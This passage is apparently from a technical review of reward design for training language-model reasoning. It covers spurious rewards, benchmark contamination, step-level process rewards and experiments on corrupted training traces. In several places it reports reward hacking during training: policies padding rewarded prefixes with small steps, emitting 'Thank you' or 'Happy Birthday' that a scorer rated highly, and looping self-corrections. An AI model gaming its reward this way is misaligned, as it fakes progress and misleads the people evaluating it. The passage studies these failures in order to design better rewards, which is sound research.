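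Clipping favours tokens that were already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. If its probability falls below 0.68, clipping favours an increase. Clipping would favour a decrease only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and runs with different random seeds got better or worse by chance.

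The effect also depends on the training settings. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10. This makes the lower limit negative. A token's probability can't fall below that limit, so this upward push can't occur.

### The contamination dispute

Wu and colleagues agree that clipping strengthens likely tokens, but argue that the likely tokens here are memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From these partial problems, it reproduced the remaining text exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

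To test the rewards on problems no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 operations. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

The evidence that the model had seen MATH-500 is strong, but the evidence that memory explains the gains is weaker, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways. For example, code reasoning may help less with arithmetic. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, fit the memory explanation better. On that test, rewards for anything other than right answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

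Memory and code reasoning could also work together, since some of the solutions the model recalls contain Python. But neither easily explains a result in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), where spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task even though it almost never writes code.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, lists the strength of the starting model as a third explanation. On this view, the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy (how widely the model spreads its choices).

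The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a version of OLMo-2 random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. According to the paper, a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

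### Controls for step rewards

Whatever the mechanism, a new step reward could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points and still do no better than a reward assigned at random. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends using spurious rewards as a control and testing on several model families.

Many studies compare step rewards with an answer reward, which is a much better baseline than the untrained model. But if training with the step reward works better, the scores may have helped for reasons unrelated to which steps they favoured. A researcher could test this by keeping the answer reward and shuffling the step scores within each trace. This would preserve the total reward and the number of scored steps, but the scores would no longer match the steps. If training worked just as well, the content of the steps could not explain the gain. Li and colleagues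 ran this kind of control when they tested SWAP with an evenly spread penalty.

A reward for a surface feature that the step scorer might favour is also worth testing. Shao and colleagues rewarded solutions for containing the word "python". This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models at least as much as telling them to use Python, which had raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 points. Other models improved little. A PRM that merely preferred solutions with code would seem to score reasoning well if researchers tested it only on Qwen2.5-Math.

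## Corrected mistakes and abandoned attempts in long reasoning traces

An answer reward gives every step of a trace the same credit, so it encourages wrong steps in solutions with right answers and discourages correct steps in solutions with wrong answers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having a language model judge every step in 1,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. The paper found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

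Half of the solutions with right answers (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. The judge probably missed some errors, since it found no wrong step in 18 solutions with wrong answers. The solutions were short, at about five steps each, because the model ran without extended reasoning.

The researchers' remedy is to reward each step against a rubric, a checklist written for the problem. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing right and wrong attempts. An item describes sound reasoning to encourage, a known error to penalise, or a valuable extra such as a cross-check. For each new attempt, a smaller model decides which items apply and which step each one belongs to. The three kinds of item have budgets of +0.8, −1.0 and +1.0, split equally among the items of that kind. If dₖ is the total for step k, the training signal for that step is

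Ψₖ = answer advantage + (dₖ − mean of dₖ) / (standard deviation of dₖ)

The mean and standard deviation come from step k in the other attempts at the same problem as well as this one.

Suppose the rubric for x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 encourages the substitution and the choice of positive roots, penalises a wrong discriminant, and gives a bonus for checking the arithmetic. The five-step trace then gets +0.4 for step 2, −1.0 for the slip, +1.0 for the check and +0.4 for the answer. The slip and the check cancel in the total, but each step still gets its own score. The comparison between attempts is cruder, because the method would compare the check with step 4 of a solution without a slip, which might be the answer.

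Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with step-wise rubric rewards, 69.0% when the rubric gave one score for the whole response, and 67.3% with answer rewards, all under the same training settings. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3%. When the researchers stopped normalising step scores across attempts, the smaller model's average fell to 56.8% and it ended up writing a single step.

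The whole-response rubric score also taught the model to correct itself much more often. Its responses to AIME 2025 problems contained 25 self-correction phrases on average, up from 0.9 before training, and 48.1% of the responses looped, for example by starting again at step 1. With step-wise rewards, the figures were 15 phrases and 26.5%. Before training, the model looped even more often (56.8%), though seldom by correcting itself. Rewarding visible checking can therefore produce a lot of checking whether or not there is anything to correct.

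### When a trace can take something back

The first-error rule suits short solutions in which each line builds on the last, since any mistake carries into later lines. Reasoning models, however, can correct a mistake and continue. If a 200-step trace has a slip in step 10 and a correction in step 11, the rule gives no credit to the last 190 steps, even if all of them are sound.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes deleting retracted steps, which would keep the rule's logic for such traces. The proposal relies on a graph showing which steps build on which, so that an error affects only the steps that extend it. In the five-step trace, step 3 would be deleted and the four remaining steps are all correct.

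*Beyond the First Error* (2025) changes the labels instead. It labels a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, but correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Under these labels, only the slip in the five-step trace would be marked wrong.

Labels based on completions have the opposite problem, because they credit a mistake that is later corrected. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find successful completions that explicitly revise the step being labeled, and no longer counts them as successes. In the earlier example, two of eight completions from the slip reached the right answer. If both did so by correcting 35 to 25, the slip's success share would fall from 0.25 to 0, and its hard label would change from 1 to 0.

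A PRM that is given only the steps up to the current one also has no way to check whether an odd-looking step turns out to be useful. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give the PRM the later steps too, along with its own judgments of the earlier ones. In their analysis, the PRM put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. They attribute the improvement mainly to the PRM no longer marking exploratory detours as errors. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the later steps lowered the F1 score on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3.

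Some of that gain may come from the final answer, which is included in the later steps and lets a PRM use a wrong answer to locate the earlier error. ProcessBench also tests only whether a model finds the first error, so a good score doesn't show that GPRM gives proper credit to corrections. Including the later steps adds little computation when the trace is already finished. In a step-by-step search, however, the policy has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it, which raised token use by 72%.

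### Crediting what came before the error

These labels still have to become a reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, keep the first-error rule but apply it only to attempts with wrong answers. In 3,000 such attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average this correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Their method, VPPO, gives each part of an attempt the following credit:

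- 1, if the final answer is right
- α, if the answer is wrong but the text comes before the first error
- 0, if the answer is wrong and the text comes at or after the first error

α is set to 0.5. Training subtracts the group's average credit, which is calculated by averaging over the tokens in each attempt and then across attempts. The table shows the result for a failed attempt, assuming that correct openings make up 34% of the text in every failed attempt.

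| Share of attempts with right answers | Answer reward, all steps | VPPO, before the error | VPPO, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 40% | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 80% | −0.80 | −0.33 | −0.83 |

VPPO's main attraction, shown in the first row, is that it still encourages correct openings when every attempt fails and an answer reward provides no learning signal. In the last row, even the correct opening gets a negative score because most attempts did better. For models that have already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues raise such scores to zero.

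In the five-step trace, VPPO would give every step full credit, including the slip, because the final answer is right. If the solver had missed the slip and answered wrongly, steps 1 and 2 would receive 0.5 each and the other steps would receive nothing. The restatement would receive as much as the substitution, and a sound second attempt after the slip would receive nothing if it also failed to reach the answer.

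The policy exploited the reward by splitting the work before an error into many small steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last tokens of the correct opening, as many as the question contains. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 35.4% accuracy over eight benchmarks, against 33.7% with GRPO. Two other models gained 1.4 and 1.9 points over GRPO. Mixing the PRM's average step score into a single reward for the whole response did worse than GRPO on all three models.

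The researchers also prove that, in a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed to learn from answers grows exponentially with depth, while the number needed with VPPO's reward grows roughly in proportion to depth. Jia and colleagues proved a much smaller gap, but only for data that cover the relevant steps well, which the policy's own attempts at a hard problem rarely do.

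Their evidence that correct openings are valuable is weaker. On eight of 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 attempts failed, but continuing from their correct openings produced at least one right answer. However, this gave each problem up to 1,024 extra tries (32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings), and the same number of fresh attempts might also have solved some of these problems.

### Letting the worst step decide

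Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give the weakest step control over the reward. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If rₜ is the PRM's score for step t of n, and step w has the lowest score, the return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w

The reasoning is that the steps before the worst one led the model to it, and the steps after it can't change the minimum. In practice, the researchers use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

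rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With the temperature T at 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The table shows both rules applied to the five-step trace, with invented PRM scores and without the comparison with other attempts.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from here on | PURE's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| 2. Substitution | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
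| 3. Arithmetic slip | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 4. Check | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5. Answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The sum rewards the slip because good steps follow it, and rewards the restatement most because it comes first. PURE avoids both faults, but it penalizes the substitution as much as the slip and gives the check no credit for saving the solution. Its rationale fits better when the worst step ruins the answer than when the model catches the error.

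Still, the minimum made training far more stable. With sums, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after about 25 updates because the PRM scored planning steps higher than solution steps, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum and no known answers, the model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for answer rewards. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

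That last gain comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% for the combined reward, 45.4% for the PRM alone and 45.3% for answers alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also a poor choice for showing that a reward's content matters, because random rewards improved it in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

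Training with only the PRM eventually failed under the minimum as well. After about 270 updates, the policy began replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Such replies contain no mathematical mistakes, and the PRM scored them highly. A reward for avoiding bad steps also needs a requirement that the solver make progress, which the known answers supplied.

### Sorting the steps of correct traces

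*Save the Good Prefix* leaves right-answer traces alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, instead apply step labels only to them. A language model sorts each step into one of five kinds:

- **Useful**: advances the solution
- **Mechanical**: correct but routine, such as substituting numbers
- **Redundant**: repeats something already established
- **Reversion**: needlessly doubts or abandons correct reasoning
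- **Error**: contains invalid reasoning

The distinction between useful and reversion steps matters for long traces, because "wait, let me reconsider" can introduce a correction or lead the model away from a correct solution. A wrong answer earns 0. A right answer earns

Q = S · (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e) · 1 / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

where S, m, d, v and e are the shares of useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps, and N is the number of steps. GRPO applies Q to the whole trace. The labels therefore help choose between traces without directing credit to particular steps within them.

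In the five-step trace, the restatement is redundant, the substitution is useful, the slip is an error, and the answer is mechanical. The check could be labeled useful because it fixes the solution, or mechanical because it is arithmetic. The table compares both labelings of the trace with a four-step solution that gets the discriminant right the first time.

| Trace | Useful share | Penalty factors | Length factor | Q |
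|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, then a useful check | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Slip, then a mechanical check | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| No slip | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

If the judge labels the check useful, the solution with a mistake earns more than the clean one, because the credit for the extra useful step exceeds the penalty for the slip. Progress rewards that drop negative scores have the same loophole. The definition of an error could widen it. The instructions for the study's separate evaluation judge exempt mistakes that the model explicitly corrects. If the training judge did the same and labeled the slip mechanical, the first score would rise to 0.20.

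SCOPE-RL raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.8% with GRPO to 66.4%, but most of the gain came before it used step labels. Its first training stage, which reached 65.9%, breaks hard problems into sub-questions with known answers and gives partial credit up to the first wrong sub-answer, a first-error rule that a program can check. The second stage, which uses the step labels, mainly shortened the traces, from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. With a different training set, the second stage raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.8%.

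The second stage also depends on how Q balances its terms. Removing the useful share, the penalties or the length factor from Q left accuracy between 58.8% and 63.3%, which is worse than stopping after the first stage. When the judge gave the whole trace a single quality score instead of labelling its steps, accuracy was 64.0%.

### Length, reviewing and failed steps

All these rewards assume that some features of a long trace are worth encouraging or discouraging. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested three candidates on ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 traces per question from each model. The candidates were:

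- **Length**, in characters
- **Review ratio**, the share of the text that checks, restates or goes back over existing material without advancing the solution
- **Failed-step fraction**, the share of steps in attempts that the model abandoned

One language model labelled the parts of each trace that were reviewing, and another turned each trace into a graph and marked the abandoned attempts. A step counts as failed if it belongs to an abandoned attempt, even if the approach was correct, so a trace can reach a wrong answer without any failed steps.

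Differences in question difficulty could distort the comparison. Suppose an easy question produces traces of 2,000 characters that are right 90% of the time, and a hard one produces traces of 20,000 characters that are right 20% of the time. Pooling them makes longer traces look much worse, even if length makes no difference within either question. The researchers therefore subtracted each question's average length from the lengths of its traces, did the same for correctness, and correlated what remained. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since these don't have both correct and incorrect traces to compare.

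Among traces for the same question, shorter ones and those with less reviewing were more often right for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where it did better with more reviewing. A lower failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor of higher accuracy, and this held for all ten models in both subjects. How early the first failed step came made little difference, and whether the model gave a specific reason for reviewing did not consistently matter.

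This comparison controls for differences between questions but not between attempts. A poor choice of method early on can lead to both abandoned branches and a wrong answer, without the branches causing the error. The results also don't directly contradict earlier reports that adding "wait" to make a model think longer improves accuracy, because a trace that runs long when the model is struggling differs from one that a researcher extended.

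The researchers then sampled 64 traces per problem and selected the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this was about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than choosing at random, and it generally beat choosing by length or review ratio. The researchers call this causal evidence, but selection doesn't change the traces, so any good predictor of correctness would improve accuracy this way. They also didn't compare the method with majority voting, which many PRMs have failed to beat.

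On a set of older competition problems, choosing the Qwen model's shortest trace, or the one with the lowest review ratio, reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that the model had seen these problems in training. Whatever the cause, a feature that predicts accuracy on one set of problems can be a bad rule for choosing answers on another.

### Is a corrected mistake harmless?

To test whether abandoned attempts hurt the reasoning that follows, Feng and colleagues edited 80 wrong-answer traces from R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace off at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

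| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a failed branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias the model even after the model abandons it.

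The experiment measures the value of the trace before and after the branch, so the difference between the first two columns is the branch's advantage with the sign reversed. But all the traces had ended in wrong answers, and this alone would make the value fall on average. Suppose 100 traces each have a value of 0.20 before a passage. The passage raises half of them to 0.40 and lowers the other half to 0, so the average is still 0.20 and the passage did no harm overall. Of the 80 traces that go on to fail, 30 come from the first half and 50 from the second, so a researcher who looked only at failures would see the average value fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

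Selection might therefore explain part of the effect, especially for the last branch, which is closest to the wrong answer. Researchers could measure how much by running the same test on traces with right answers, or by deleting stretches of similar length that the model never abandoned.

R1 did almost as well with a summary of the failed branch as with the branch deleted, which is some evidence that the full text does more harm than the information that an approach failed. The full text may leave wrong intermediate results for the model to reuse. For gpt-oss-120b's first branch, however, the summary recovered only a small part of the loss.

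In mathematics, a mistake that the model has fully retracted uses extra tokens but does not make the final derivation invalid. But an agent that has already deleted a file because of a mistake can't undo the damage by correcting its reasoning.

In training, a mistake and its correction need separate scores. Progress rewards provide these as long as they include negative scores for steps that lose progress. Penalising every step after the mistake would discourage the model from checking its work.

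## Training on altered traces: does the content of the steps matter?

Feng and colleagues cut failed branches out of traces that a model then continued. Researchers can also alter the traces a model is trained on, changing one feature, such as the digits or the order of the steps, and leaving the rest alone. If the model does as well as one trained on the original traces, the feature seems incidental to learning, and a designer might conclude that a step reward can ignore it.

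Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example traces by raising the probability of every token in them. This amounts to setting Ψ to 1 in the update rule Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s), for sound steps and mistakes alike. The model usually did not write the traces itself.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which normally writes short solutions, on a set of 4,618 traces and on altered versions of that set. The original traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, and all reached the right answer. For one altered version, they replaced these traces with others that reached wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

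| Training traces | Accuracy | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | |
| Original | 66.3% | +12.1 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | +8.9 |
| 70% of digits made random | 62.0% | +7.8 |
| All digits made random | 2.7% | −51.5 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | +8.8 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | +1.9 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% | −4.7 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% | −9.7 |

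(The paper prints an average of 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical and the content of individual steps has little effect. The replacement steps all came from traces with correct answers and made sense on their own, yet they did more harm than wrong answers did. Models trained on these traces would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", with nothing before it to reconsider. A reward model that scores each step in isolation could give such steps high scores.

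The content changes had more than a "little effect", since wrong answers removed about a quarter of the gain from training and random digits removed about a third. But some of these differences may be noise, because one benchmark has only 30 problems, and removing 20% of the "wait"-type words lowered accuracy more than removing 50% of them. The losses of 10 to 22 points from full shuffling, deletion and replacement are too large to dismiss as noise.

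### What a corrupted trace still contains

The experiment with random digits is weaker evidence than it seems. When 70% of the digits are made random, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, because a random digit is correct one time in ten. Each of the other nine digits appears with probability 0.07. A model that learned these frequencies and wrote the most likely digit would still get the arithmetic right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and there is nothing to learn, which fits the collapse to 2.7%. The digits mattered a great deal, even though the model could tolerate noise in them.

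Wrong-answer traces have the same problem, since many of their steps are sound. Xie and colleagues found that about half the steps in Qwen3-8B's wrong-answer solutions were correct. To test what happens as the sound material disappears, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a 27-billion-parameter model write deliberately bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with the same model's right-answer solutions, trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture, and tested it on MATH-500.

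| Share of deliberately bad solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained model scored 12%, so training only on bad solutions made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong-answer solutions from the same 27-billion-parameter model gave a score of 19%. Chandra and colleagues read ten of these solutions and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. A wrong final answer is therefore an unreliable sign of wrong steps, and an experiment that changes only the answers provides little evidence about whether steps need to be valid.

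Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% when trained on traces with right answers and 16% when trained on traces with wrong answers.

The wording of the solutions also affected learning. Gemma-2-2B reached only 17% on MATH-500 after training on correct solutions written by people. When Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase the same solutions without changing the mathematics, accuracy rose to 20%. For a 9-billion-parameter model, it rose from 30% to 37%. They suggest that models learn more easily from text closer to what they would write themselves.

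A pretrained model may also already know the content that the researchers corrupt. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 84.8% of MATH-500 before it saw any of the 4,618 traces, so it had little arithmetic left to learn from them. It could learn from the traces to check its work and change course, and do the arithmetic using what it already knew. Training traces might then not need correct arithmetic, even though the model still needs it to solve problems.

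### Four behaviours and wrong answers

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) also used Countdown in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. In one example, the solver has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

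The researchers looked for an explanation in four behaviours. Verification checks an intermediate result, and backtracking abandons an approach that is failing. Subgoal setting breaks the problem into smaller parts, and backward chaining works back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it. The researchers used a language model to count these behaviours in the traces. Before training, all four were more common in Qwen's traces.

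To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples that showed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. When the examples instead contained placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer traces alone did not explain the improvement. Examples that showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers.

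This last result has the same limitation as the other wrong-answer experiments. A failed Countdown attempt can contain correct sums and a correct observation that 8 × 35 is too high, so the result does not show that training on false checks would have worked too.

The researchers also did not reward the behaviours. Fine-tuning made them available, and reinforcement learning selected among them. When the fine-tuning examples showed all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Later in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on each attempt and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A reward for visible verification would have worked against this change. It might also have encouraged needless checking, as happened with the whole-response rubric that Xie and colleagues tested.

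Examples from Countdown may have just taught Llama how to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues trained one version on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in the four behaviours, and another on an equal amount with few of them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first version performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little. This strengthens the case that the behaviours themselves helped, though Countdown was still the only test.

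*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) built artificial search traces with a controlled number of backtracks and found that reinforcement learning worked best when this number suited the difficulty of the task.

### The same problems from two teachers

Training on right-answer traces for the same problems can also give very different results depending on which model wrote the traces. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only those with right answers. They fine-tuned four models on each set. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models trained on gpt-oss traces scored higher, by about five percentage points for each of the three Qwen models and by 21 points for Llama3.1-8B.

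The two sets differ in many ways, so the researchers had a language model classify the steps. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued an existing line of reasoning. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5% and 74.6%. R1 also followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Models trained on R1's traces learned to do the same and sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

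Li, Xi and colleagues then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained new models. Models trained on the gpt-oss traces lost more accuracy than those trained on the R1 traces, which lost little and sometimes improved. The same alteration can therefore make steps look essential in one set of traces and dispensable in another. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that effects also differ within a trace, as replacing middle segments made the answer easier for a model to predict, while replacing the beginning or end made it harder.

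A second intervention filtered R1's traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| R1 traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4% |
| Half with the lowest share of branching words | 59.6% |
| Half with the highest share of branching words | 56.2% |
| All except the longest fifth | 54.5% |

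Removing the longest traces made the model worse, so the filter did not work simply by shortening the data. But filtering out a trace also removes its problem from the training set, so the changed mix of problems could explain part of the gain.

These results complicate the explanation that models learn best from text close to their own. The models fitted R1's traces much more closely than gpt-oss's, with a final training loss of about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.6, but learned less from them. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the low loss to routine, predictable tokens. The losses on words that mark a turn in the reasoning differed much less between the two sets of traces.

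They also seem to conflict with the benefit of backtracking on Countdown. But Llama-3.2-3B rarely backtracked before it saw the examples, while R1's traces often moved from one undeveloped idea to the next. A fixed reward for every change of approach could help a model that rarely backtracks and harm one that already changes approach too often. Feng and colleagues' finding that right-answer traces contain fewer abandoned steps is consistent with that harm.

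### Search traces from the wrong maze

Training a model from scratch removes the possibility that it already knows the subject. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

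f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to that cell and h is its distance from the goal if there were no walls. Each line of a trace records the algorithm adding a cell to its list or finishing with one. A program can replay these operations and tell exactly whether a trace is valid, which is rarely possible for reasoning in ordinary language.

The researchers trained one model on mazes with correct traces. For a second model, they kept the mazes and correct paths but swapped the traces between problems, so each trace described a search of an unrelated maze. They trained a third model on paths alone. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, with the search written in English. All the models in the table learned from mazes of the same type.

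| Model and test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| From scratch, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

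Models trained from scratch benefited about as much from traces of the wrong maze as from correct ones. The wrong traces cannot have revealed the path, so they must have helped in another way, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it answered. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

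Another possible reason is that a correct search trace is harder to produce. Across the test sets, the model trained on correct traces broke the required format in 35.8% of its traces, compared with 10.1% for the model trained on swapped ones. Some of that model's failures may therefore come from mistakes in writing out a long search trace.

The content of the search clearly mattered for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe its results as largely consistent with the others. In their table, correct traces beat swapped traces on all five types of maze, by almost 23 points on long corridors. Swapped traces also did worse than no traces on four of the five.

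The content of the steps also mattered for grade-school mathematics problems whose traces a program can check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on clean traces generalised far better to problems needing more steps than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones. The maze result therefore does not hold for every task, even among small, checkable ones.

In both studies, however, a right answer was weak evidence of a valid trace. In the maze experiments, 97.7% of the right answers on familiar mazes came with valid traces, but in a separate test on mazes needing longer searches than any in training, the share fell to 51.8%. In the mathematics study, the share of right answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. Half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of syntax and arithmetic,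 so a step reward based on those checks alone would have given them full marks.

### From imitation to reward

A reward may still need to account for whether steps are valid, even if a model can learn from invalid ones. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, examined both stages of training. They inserted six kinds of error into GSM8K solutions, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, and carried each error through the later calculations. In some versions they corrupted only the trace or only the answer. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data.

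Average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% with the original solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. These figures count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. Reinforcement learning on uncorrupted problems then brought the models back to about 60%, regardless of which solutions they had been fine-tuned on. Even the model with the worst starting point ended less than two points below the one fine-tuned on the original solutions. Accuracy before reinforcement learning barely correlated with accuracy after it.

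Fine-tuning still helped, since reinforcement learning without it reached only 35.0%. Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised this to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of a solution from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. The scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format, so part of the benefit may come from learning this format. Eight correct sums gave 60.9%, and it is hard to see why models would learn more from false sums, so differences of this size between starting points may be partly chance.

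The reward in these experiments was always correct, so it could repair bad habits by continuing to favour right answers. A corrupt reward provides no such correction, and performance collapsed when Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers on newly generated arithmetic problems.

Imitation data also contain a fixed set of mistakes, whereas a policy can produce more of whatever a faulty reward reinforces. A few one-word steps in a large set of examples would probably do little harm, but Gao and colleagues' model filled its solutions with them once they earned a reward. So a model's ability to learn well despite a flaw in its training examples is poor evidence that a step reward can safely ignore the same flaw.

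Even a feature that matters in fine-tuning data may not need a reward. The format of a solution was very important in Misra and colleagues' data, but once a model has learned the format, every attempt at a problem may earn the same format reward. Under GRPO, that reward then has no effect.

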